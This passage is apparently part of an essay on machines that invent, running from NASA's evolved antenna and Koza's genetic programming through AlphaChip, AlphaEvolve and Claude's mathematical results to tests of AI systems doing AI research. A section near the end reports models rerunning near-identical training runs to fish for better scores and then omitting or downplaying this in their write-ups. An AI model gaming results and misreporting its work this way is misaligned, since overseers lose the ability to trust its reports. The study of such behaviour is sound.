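While the first antennas were in flight testing, NASA moved the mission from an orbit reaching about 35,000 kilometres to a much lower one. The antennas now had to work almost straight up as well as towards the sides, and a design with four symmetrical arms sends no signal straight up. The team switched to a single arm and banned branches, which were hard to build accurately. It also rewrote the fitness measure to favour an even signal, because the satellites spun 40 times a minute. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the team designed, built and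 tested two new prototypes within a month of the change. One of the new designs flew on 22 March 2006 and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

A contractor had also designed an antenna by conventional means. Efficiency was 38% with two of the contractor's antennas on a satellite and 93% with two evolved ones. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional one. This is a single comparison by the team that made the evolved antenna, but that antenna did fly, a test none of Koza's circuits had to pass.

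The month-long redesign is better evidence for LaTorra than the list of reinvented patents, because it covers testing a prototype as well as designing one. It also shows that the work people still had to do limited the gain. The search could only produce antennas with four arms, so it took people who understood antennas to see that four was the wrong number for the new orbit. Their work, plus building and testing, still came to 60% of the conventional effort.

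### Few customers for the invention machine

The examiner of the January 2005 patent on Koza's evolved controllers did not know that a computer had produced the invention. Popular Science compared this to passing a Turing test, although people had written the application and the patent names Keane, Koza and Streeter as the inventors. Koza next wanted an evolved invention that sold well, and in 2006 he was still looking for a problem that people would pay to have solved.

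His machine could still invent. Starting from 75,000 random lens designs, it produced a telescope eyepiece after 295 generations. The eyepiece had a 65-degree field of view, ten degrees wider than that of a recently patented design, and did not infringe the patent.

By 2010, Koza had counted 76 human-competitive results, up from 36 in 2003, in fields that now included photonics and the repair of faulty software. He predicted that cheaper computing would produce such results at a growing rate. The rate had risen only from about four a year before 2003 to about six a year afterwards. At Eder's rate, computing per dollar would have risen 25-fold in those seven years. Koza listed only the results he knew of, so the later count may be too low, but it would have to be very incomplete for the rate of results to have grown as fast as computing per dollar.

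Analogue designers, whose patents had supplied many of the early results, hardly used the method. Their main objection was that the resulting circuits might not be robust. Transistors vary slightly from one to the next, and a circuit also has to work despite changes in temperature and supply voltage. A search that tests each candidate only under ideal conditions will readily select designs that fail once they are manufactured. To prevent this, the computer has to simulate each candidate many times with slightly different components.

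That would have stretched a search for a moderately complex circuit to about 150 years on 1,000 one-gigahertz processors. Koza's recent-patent circuits had taken 80 hours on 1,000 slower processors. Cutting 150 years to 80 hours would take 14 doublings in speed, or 21 years at Eder's rate. Even that estimate assumes the problem stays the same, but it gets worse as transistors shrink, because smaller transistors vary more.

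*Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) describes MOJITO, a system that assembles circuits only from building blocks that experts already trust. This makes the results much easier to accept and the search much shorter, but it also moves more of the inventing back to the people who supply the blocks.

Distrust extended beyond circuit design. *It's the Journey Not the Destination* (2020) surveyed 23 practitioners about software that optimises designs by evolution. They cared more about seeing how the algorithm reached its results than about getting good ones, and they wanted to stay involved in the design. The sample is small, but the finding fits the history of analogue design. It suggests that a faster search alone would not have shortened Eder's deployment lag by much.

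### Google's learned chip layout

Makers of digital chips had less reason to be wary, since programs had been positioning their logic gates for years. Engineers still often placed the largest components, mainly memories, by hand. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature in June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to do it. The network placed these components one at a time, another program filled in the gates, and the network received a reward based on estimated wire length and crowding. It was trained on 20 sections of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The paper reported that it could then lay out a new section in under six hours, and that the results matched or beat layouts that took engineers months.

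Google later released much of the code but kept the TPU designs private. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public designs. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually did better than Google's method. They also found that Google's code started with gate positions from a commercial tool, a step that improved its results but was missing from the Nature paper.

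Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not first trained the method on earlier chips, had used far less computing and had stopped training too soon. The first objection is serious because learning from earlier chips was the method's main idea. Nature reviewed the original paper and left it in place with an addendum. Google, which now calls the method AlphaChip, reported in 2024 that the method had placed 25 blocks of its latest TPU with 6.2% less wire than its engineers' layouts.

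Google's repeated use of the method is good evidence that the layouts work, but weaker evidence that they are better than those from a well-run commercial tool. Outsiders cannot determine whether they are better without the TPU designs. Even by Google's account, the method speeds up one step in a process whose largest cost was verification.

### A drug designed in 18 months

In medicine, the stages after design take longer, and the law requires them. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, began work around 2019 on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its software chose a protein to target, TNIK, and then generated molecules that might block it. By early 2021 the company had a candidate drug, later named rentosertib. The company said it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the candidate, work that often takes several years.

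| Step | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate chosen | Early 2021 |
| First dose in a volunteer | November 2021 |
| Main safety trials begin | February 2022 |
| First trial in patients | 2023 to 2024 |
| Patient results published | June 2025 |

The patient trial enrolled 71 people for 12 weeks of treatment. The amount of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 who took the highest daily dose, and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on a placebo. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial mainly tested safety. A drug for this disease normally needs a much larger trial, which takes a year or more to recruit patients and then treats each one for about a year. Even if Insilico had started such a trial as soon as it published these results, the trial would still be running in December 2026, so the drug remains experimental.

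After 18 months of design, the drug has spent more than four years in testing, and the longest trial is still to come. Software might eventually make some trials unnecessary by choosing drugs that fail less often, but one promising drug isn't enough evidence to tell whether it does.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

While these tools were improving, research as a whole was getting harder. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using a simple identity:

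growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Transistor density on chips had grown about 35% a year since 1971, doubling roughly every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate had not changed, each researcher's contribution to it must have fallen 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years.

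Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so a company that buys a million dollars' worth of design software appears to have hired more people. Some of the 18-fold increase in researchers is spending on the tools themselves. Even so, the tools did not stop the total cost of each doubling from rising.

The design productivity gap shows how this can happen even as tools improve. Between 1990 and 2003, output per designer rose 31-fold, but the number of gates on a chip, doubling every two years, rose 90-fold. A company that wanted to fill the whole chip with new logic would have needed about three times as many designers. At the rate Bloom and his co-authors found, the number of researchers needed would have grown by a similar factor, 2.4, over the same period.

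Machines that invent can therefore be very useful without speeding up technological progress. To speed it up, they have to add research effort faster than the problems get harder. On the figures for chips, each doubling of density takes about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose a new tool made every researcher ten times as productive overnight, and neither the tool nor the number of researchers changed after that. The next doubling would take ten weeks instead of two years, but each later one would take longer than the one before. After about 17 doublings, over some 12 years, the pace would be back to one every two years and still slowing.

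## Language models as inventors, 2025 and 2026

Koza's circuits, NASA's antenna and Google's chip layouts each came from a search built for one kind of object. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, is far less specialised, because it can write and revise programs on almost any subject. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to mutate programs in an evolutionary search much like Koza's.

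### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe a loop that starts after a person supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator that scores every program the system tries.

1. The system draws some of the better programs so far from a database and puts them into a prompt.
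2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best programs that also work correctly join the database, and the loop starts again.

The database can hold several separate populations, or keep the best program of each length and complexity, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

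*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system in the terms of genetic programming, with a population, mutations and a fitness function that the user typically provides. The important change is that a language model makes the mutations. Koza's computer swapped and replaced branches at random, so it had to try huge numbers of circuits to find a few improvements. Because a language model has learned from a lot of published code and mathematics, it can borrow a technique that worked on another problem, or change several parts of a program at once so that they still fit together.

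Lenat found that small changes to a heuristic almost always ruined it until he designed a language in which such changes made sense. Language models can propose sensible changes in ordinary programming languages, so nobody has to design a new language for each subject.

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the usual method and 49 by a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for such methods over 15 mutations, and the rewritten program found one that takes 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

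The model's knowledge came from people too, which matters for I, the human input per problem in Koza's A/I ratio. In the formula I = F ÷ n + m, a language model makes the shared preparation F enormous. But the same model is used for a vast number of problems, n, so in practice I depends mostly on m, the work of setting up each new problem.

Reports differ widely on how long people take to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems and set up most of the experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Both reports are believable because some problems are much easier to specify than others. The problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one already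 defines how to score a solution, but scientists with a less clearly defined problem often learn what they should have asked for only when they see the first results.

On the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. Koza gave no such success rate for his 36 results, so the objection about selective reporting is weaker for AlphaEvolve.

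*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports the human and machine contributions to one result separately. The matrix multiplication exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows as the matrices get larger. It is 3 for the usual method, and mathematicians had shown that the best possible method has an exponent below 2.371339. The ten researchers reformulated the calculation used to derive that limit and wrote a better program for it, which lowered the limit by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved their program, bringing the total reduction to 0.000162.

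By that count, people supplied 60% of the gain and the machine 40%, the same split Lenat estimated for EURISKO's war fleet. But the shares aren't really separable, because AlphaEvolve started from the researchers' program.

*Smallest Multiplicative Stretch for an α-APASP* (2026) cites a paper of 2 October 2026, in OpenAI's mathematics repository, that lowers the limit to 9/4, or 2.25. This improvement is about 750 times as large as the one in August. AlphaEvolve had been tuning an existing method, which can miss much larger improvements.

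### What the gains were worth

Google has deployed many of AlphaEvolve's programs. The table combines Google's 2025 announcement with a later report, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Use | Reported gain |
| --- | --- |
| Scheduling work in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing |
| Matrix multiplication in training Gemini | 23% faster, for 1% less training time |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Fewer bits for the same function |
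| Choosing what to keep in fast memory | Two days of work instead of months |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less surplus writing to storage |

These savings are valuable at Google's scale but small next to the usual fall in computing prices. At Eder's halving time of 18 months, prices fall 0.7% in less than six days. To match that trend through better software alone, Google would need about 66 separate savings of 0.7% every year.

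The training figures illustrate Hanson's bottleneck. Making a step 23% faster saves 19% of the time that step takes. If that shortened the whole run by only 1%, the step must have taken about 5% of the run, so even making it instant would have saved only about 5%.

LaTorra's argument is stronger on the time from design to use. An improved scheduling program needs no factory, and Google had already run this one for over a year when it announced AlphaEvolve. Google has also found paying customers, which Koza was still looking for in 2006. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), of Google Cloud, announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025, and Google opened it to all customers in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic found delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than its already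 heavily optimised ones.

Google isn't the only supplier. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### An algorithm nobody had asked for

By 2026 general-purpose models could also invent without an evaluator written for the problem. In February, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem about cycles in networks after Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on it. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) welcomed a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving."

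A more important result came in October, when *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems must be hard. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades without a substantial improvement on either method, computer scientists hypothesized that none was possible. The paper gives methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

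Claude had found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed a fast algorithm, first for average cases and then for the worst case. It wrote 16 million tokens, or pieces of words, with no human input.

At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the session would have cost $800, or two days' pay for an engineer earning $100,000 a year. That figure excludes any failed sessions, but even a hundred of them would not make the result expensive.

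People had already done much of the work without knowing how it would be used. The algorithm adapts one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the steps that contribute only to unwanted answers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Computer scientists had also spent years proving that a fast solution to one problem in this family would give fast solutions to others. They wrote these proofs to show that problems were hard, but combined with the new algorithm, the proofs yielded dozens of faster algorithms for related problems.

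Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two researchers in September. They worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of its steps with published results, and derived a version that can answer questions not specified in advance. This took them at most five weeks, since the paper came out in early October. Claude helped with the writing and the details. An internal Claude model then translated the main results into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

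The result will not make any product faster yet. For an input of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², before counting any overhead. One of the paper's main calculations gives a meaningful guarantee only for tables with more than 4⁵⁹ columns, a number with 36 digits. The result is a major discovery about what computers can do in principle, but it has not yet raised productivity, which is LaTorra's test.

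### The invariant subspace problem

The second case comes from pure mathematics. An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space while preserving addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every operator maps some line into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, if there is a limit on how much it stretches distances, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself.

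People had got the invariant subspace problem wrong before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on a Spanish mathematics blog, reports that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes. They withdrew it after a gap came to light a few days later. Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, also argued that the answer was yes in a 2023 preprint.

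The answer is no. On 14 November 2026 an internal Claude model finished constructing an operator that has no such subspace. Nine days earlier, while working on the proof, it had read a construction from OpenAI's October result on a weaker version of the problem. OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks separate, whereas Claude's coupled copies of the same block through small disturbances. Researchers at Anthropic read and confirmed the argument, worked with Claude on the wording, and published a five-page paper with a Lean proof on 2 December.

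The remaining human task was to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine compares the Lean version with the paper, and a separate document lists small differences, such as an extra factor of two in one estimate. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof independently and ran it through three proof checkers. It also confirmed that the formal statement matches the Hilbert-space problem. When the auditors deleted the condition that the subspace must be closed, the proof failed, as it should, because the theorem is false without that condition. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since written an explanation of the construction for human readers.

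### Chips from a page of requirements

Chip design is closer to what Eder and LaTorra had in mind, but the evidence there is thinner. Three projects show what models have achieved.

| Project | What people specified | What the machine produced | Manufactured? | People involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025–2026 | An existing TPU circuit | A more efficient version | Yes, as part of a TPU | Google's chip engineers; no number given |
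| Design Conductor, March 2026 | 219 words of requirements | Complete layout of a small processor | No | Three named authors and the rest of the Verkor team |
| RISC-V processors, October 2026 | A starting design, goals and directions | Improved processor designs | Tested on a programmable chip | One person in charge, by the paper's description |

The second project is the most ambitious. Verkor, a start-up, gave its agent the requirements for a processor core, and the agent produced a finished layout file in 12 hours. The core would run at 1.48 GHz and perform about as well as a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares the 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months usual for a commercial chip. This comparison overstates the agent's advantage, since commercial chips are far more complex and have to work once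 manufactured. Verkor never had its core manufactured. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, the company validated it only in simulation and laid it out with an academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process.

The 219 words were only part of the specification. The agent also had RISC-V, a public standard that defines what every instruction must do, and could check its work against a reference simulator. Verkor found that the requirements had to be tight and measurable, so an engineer who knew what to ask for was still doing part of the design. Without a target for clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. When the requirements included that target, the agent measured its own designs until one met it.

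The agent used many tens of billions of tokens. Agents mostly reread earlier text, which costs less than writing new text, so this estimate assumes an average of $1 per million tokens. Thirty billion tokens would then cost $30,000, which is what the ITRS cost model allowed for about three weeks of an engineer's time and software in 2003. Whether that is cheap depends on how long a good engineer would need to design such a small core, which nobody seems to have measured. The agents are also improving. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on a framework for AI-driven chip research, cites a second version of Verkor's agent that built an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours.

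*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), which covers the October project, describes more clearly who did what. A person set goals, suggested directions such as running instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents wrote and verified the processor code, tested it on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), and used the measured performance to choose the next change. The person worked more like a manager than a designer, but contributed the most important architectural ideas in the paper's account.

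Language models still cannot design larger chips. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks in physical chip design and found that they were much better at understanding the concepts than at using the tools. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called designing a whole graphics processor from a prompt a distant goal. On this evidence, Eder's economic crossover may have arrived for some small, standard processors, but it has not arrived for the "general design tasks" he specified.

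### The objections of 2003, reconsidered

Nobody gave Claude a list of permitted components for the 3SUM algorithm or chose a notation that would make the answer short. This greatly weakens the objection critics could raise against Koza and Lenat, that people had built the space the machine searched. Claude combined ideas from human publications, as human inventors do.

It is less clear whether language models can find new needs. The model in the cryptography session dropped its assigned task for a more valuable one, finding a faster 3SUM algorithm. Neither EURISKO nor genetic programming could have made that switch. But computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades, so the model recognised an existing need rather than discovering a new one.

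Mathematics largely no longer needs a new fitness measure for every kind of problem, because Lean can check any proof in any field once somebody has stated the theorem. Koza's method could not have made much use of Lean, since his search relied on partial credit and a proof either passes or fails. Language models can work towards a complete proof without partial credit because they have some ability to recognise a promising argument before it is finished.

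Checking is also becoming automatic. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in just under two weeks, using about six billion tokens. The agents did not invent the mathematics, which was Andrew Wiles's work from the 1990s. Another program confirmed that the theorem they proved matched the statement already in Lean's main library. Where people have agreed on a formal statement, a machine can make this comparison, which human readers had to make for the invariant subspace proof.

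Engineers can also state and prove properties of software and circuits, but each proof covers only the property someone chose to state. For example, a proof that a program can never crash with a memory error would not show that it does what its users want.

Automatic checking could matter more to chip makers than faster design, because verification was already their largest design cost in 2003. A proof that a circuit matches its specification would remove some of that work, but it would not show that the specification was right or that the factory could make the chip reliably.

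The objection about simulators still applies to most other physical products. An evaluator can test a scheduling program in seconds or minutes, and an FPGA can test a processor without a new production run. But Insilico's lung drug has to be tested in patients who each take it for months, and using a model to propose better molecules faster would not remove that wait.

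## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improves AI. Its product is a better inventor, whereas inventing a better delivery route or lung drug doesn't make the inventor better at inventing. If a model helps train a successor that is better at research, that successor can contribute more to the next model, and the gains can compound as Good described in 1965. Koza's and Lenat's programs never reached this stage.

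In July 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller language model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts every model in the family below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. Evidence from inside the laboratories is hard to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

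In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which models had to find a new training method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

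| | TasteVal | InnovationEval | Kirgis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people supplied | Problem, data and an automatic score | Problem, code and a strong existing method | A research question |
| Computing per attempt | Up to 40 GPU-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours | Hundreds of GPU-hours |
| Human standard | Best of at least two experts under the same limits | A published method that worked | A paper good enough for a leading conference |
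| Best result in the main test | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency | 15% of the human method's gain | 2 out of 6, a rejection |

### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but they published an unused one. The task is to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection and is scored by its average error on good text, with each language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so an equal split would repeat the Zulu text four or five times. A researcher has to find out whether the repetition does any harm and which pages are junk, and every test uses up computing time.

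The model being tested only described experiments. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (an NVIDIA data-centre chip) and reported the results. The 24 human experts used the same agent to run their experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field first and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure is

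compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

with both times taken at the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results often differed by orders of magnitude from task to task. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks, though leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its score.

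A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. For this narrow job, Eder's economic crossover has clearly arrived. But a person still had to spend about 30 hours setting each task. At the experts' rate of $119 an hour, that time would cost about $3,600, nearly 13 times as much as the run. As with Koza's circuits, cheaper computing does not reduce these hours. A laboratory would probably need fewer hours, since some of the time went into making the tasks hard to cheat on.

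The fixed coding agent doesn't seem to explain the strong result. When Opus 4.8 chose the experiments and did the coding itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only chose them. Nobody ran the same check on the experts, who might have done better if they could have seen the code.

Models also do well in other tests with a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues list several in which agents beat human experts, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model. Clark's newsletter *ImportAI 449* describes "startling growth" on PostTrainBench, which has models post-train smaller ones.

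### Finding a new method

TasteVal rewards good use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Some 1,600 further experiments from the best runs had no new components either. This is limited evidence about the models' ability to invent, because the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a component. Forty hours on one chip is little time to invent something, and the tasks evidently didn't require it.

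Epoch AI's test did require it. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper and had no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

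The standard was harsh because people published SDPO after it worked, and nobody knows how many other researchers used as much computing power on ideas that failed. Most human projects would score poorly if measured as a percentage of a successful paper's gain. One invention is also a very small sample. Fable 5 may also have been handicapped, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

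Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the original result even though their training data apparently covered SDPO. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly, so a shortage of ideas can't fully explain the gap.

Language models can invent, since an internal Claude model found the 3SUM algorithm that Alman and Vassilevska Williams published the same month. That model may have been more capable than the ones Epoch AI tested. Mathematics is also an easier field to invent in, because a correct proof settles whether an idea works. Testing a new training method takes hours of training, and random variation can hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one.

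### Deciding what the evidence shows

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents running Claude Opus 4.8 do research without a score to measure their progress. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data reaching a model have drifted from what it was built for. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and credits for experiments.

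The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People patched one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, though they thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. The agents went wrong after early tests failed. Using artificial shifts in the data, the detector agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion one original author called "a huge leap".

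The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, but they lacked the judgement to see which criticisms were fatal and start again. It is less clear how good the reviewing program was, because both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejected everything would have done just as well.

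The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, they released the reviews and many of the logs, and a rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software had much the same faults. Sol found a real dataset with the kind of drift it needed, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

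Narrower tests of judgement give similar results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for chance. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches, though this test would penalise a brilliant idea that nobody else had. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar weakness in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

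### Whether people can trust the write-up

When Epoch AI's two original contestants, Fable 5 and Sol, stopped making progress, they inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

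Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In TasteVal, an automated auditor found no rule-breaking in the official submissions of the leading models, including Opus 5.5. The incentives probably explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's models were trying to raise a number and had no honest way to raise it by much. Kirgis's agents had no number to raise, and Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks and prompts to discourage cheating.

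Part of the problem may be poor scientific practice. The strongest human experts in TasteVal used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A laboratory that can't trust a model's write-up needs someone to check it, which uses up part of the time the model saved.

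### How fast the gap is closing

Of the three experiments, only TasteVal tested enough models to show trends. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. At these rates, the compute multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year and the quality of results about 1.8-fold.

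Both can be true because extra computing often improves results only slightly. If each doubling of computing raises a researcher's score by 5%, a model that scores 5% higher than its rival at every stage needs only half the computing to match the rival's score. The faster trend matters more to a laboratory that is short of computing for experiments, but the discoveries themselves may not be improving at the same speed.

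Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the score on four tasks, so that models had to judge for themselves whether they were improving. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be chance. But if a missing score halves the multiplier and the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, models would reach the same multiplier on messier problems only about three months later. Other skills are improving more slowly. The best models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction of an experiment's result, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it in October 2030.

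Epoch AI's result has no such trend, and repeating the same test can't produce one because newer models have already been trained on the answer, so each round needs a new human invention. The most recent evidence on judgement comes from METR. Its original tests had shown the length of task that models could complete doubling every four months, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued rapid progress on some tasks, but METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried these two models, the newest available to the public, on Epoch AI's real tasks, and they also failed to meet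 the organisation's standard for its own employees.

All of these experiments are small by the standards of a leading laboratory. OpenRSI, a planned benchmark, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run, and the largest would use about 520 times TasteVal's compute budget. At that scale a researcher can't try dozens of variations, and a bad choice wastes far more compute. Models might be relatively better or worse at such work, and these studies can't show which.

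Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, according to The Decoder. But some of these decisions matter more than others. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and its work over the remaining days did not fix the paper.

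## Adoption and output since 2022

AI laboratories use their own models as soon as they can. LaTorra claimed that useful deployment by everyone else might be quicker than it had been for personal computers. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, allows a fair test of this claim because it can do some inventing and ordinary offices now use it.

### Generative AI and the PC, year by year

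The best comparison comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey about 5,000 working-age Americans every quarter. They ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They modeled the wording on a question about computers first used in a US government survey in 1984. In their 2024 paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they count the years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they take to be the IBM PC (August 1981) and ChatGPT (November 2022).

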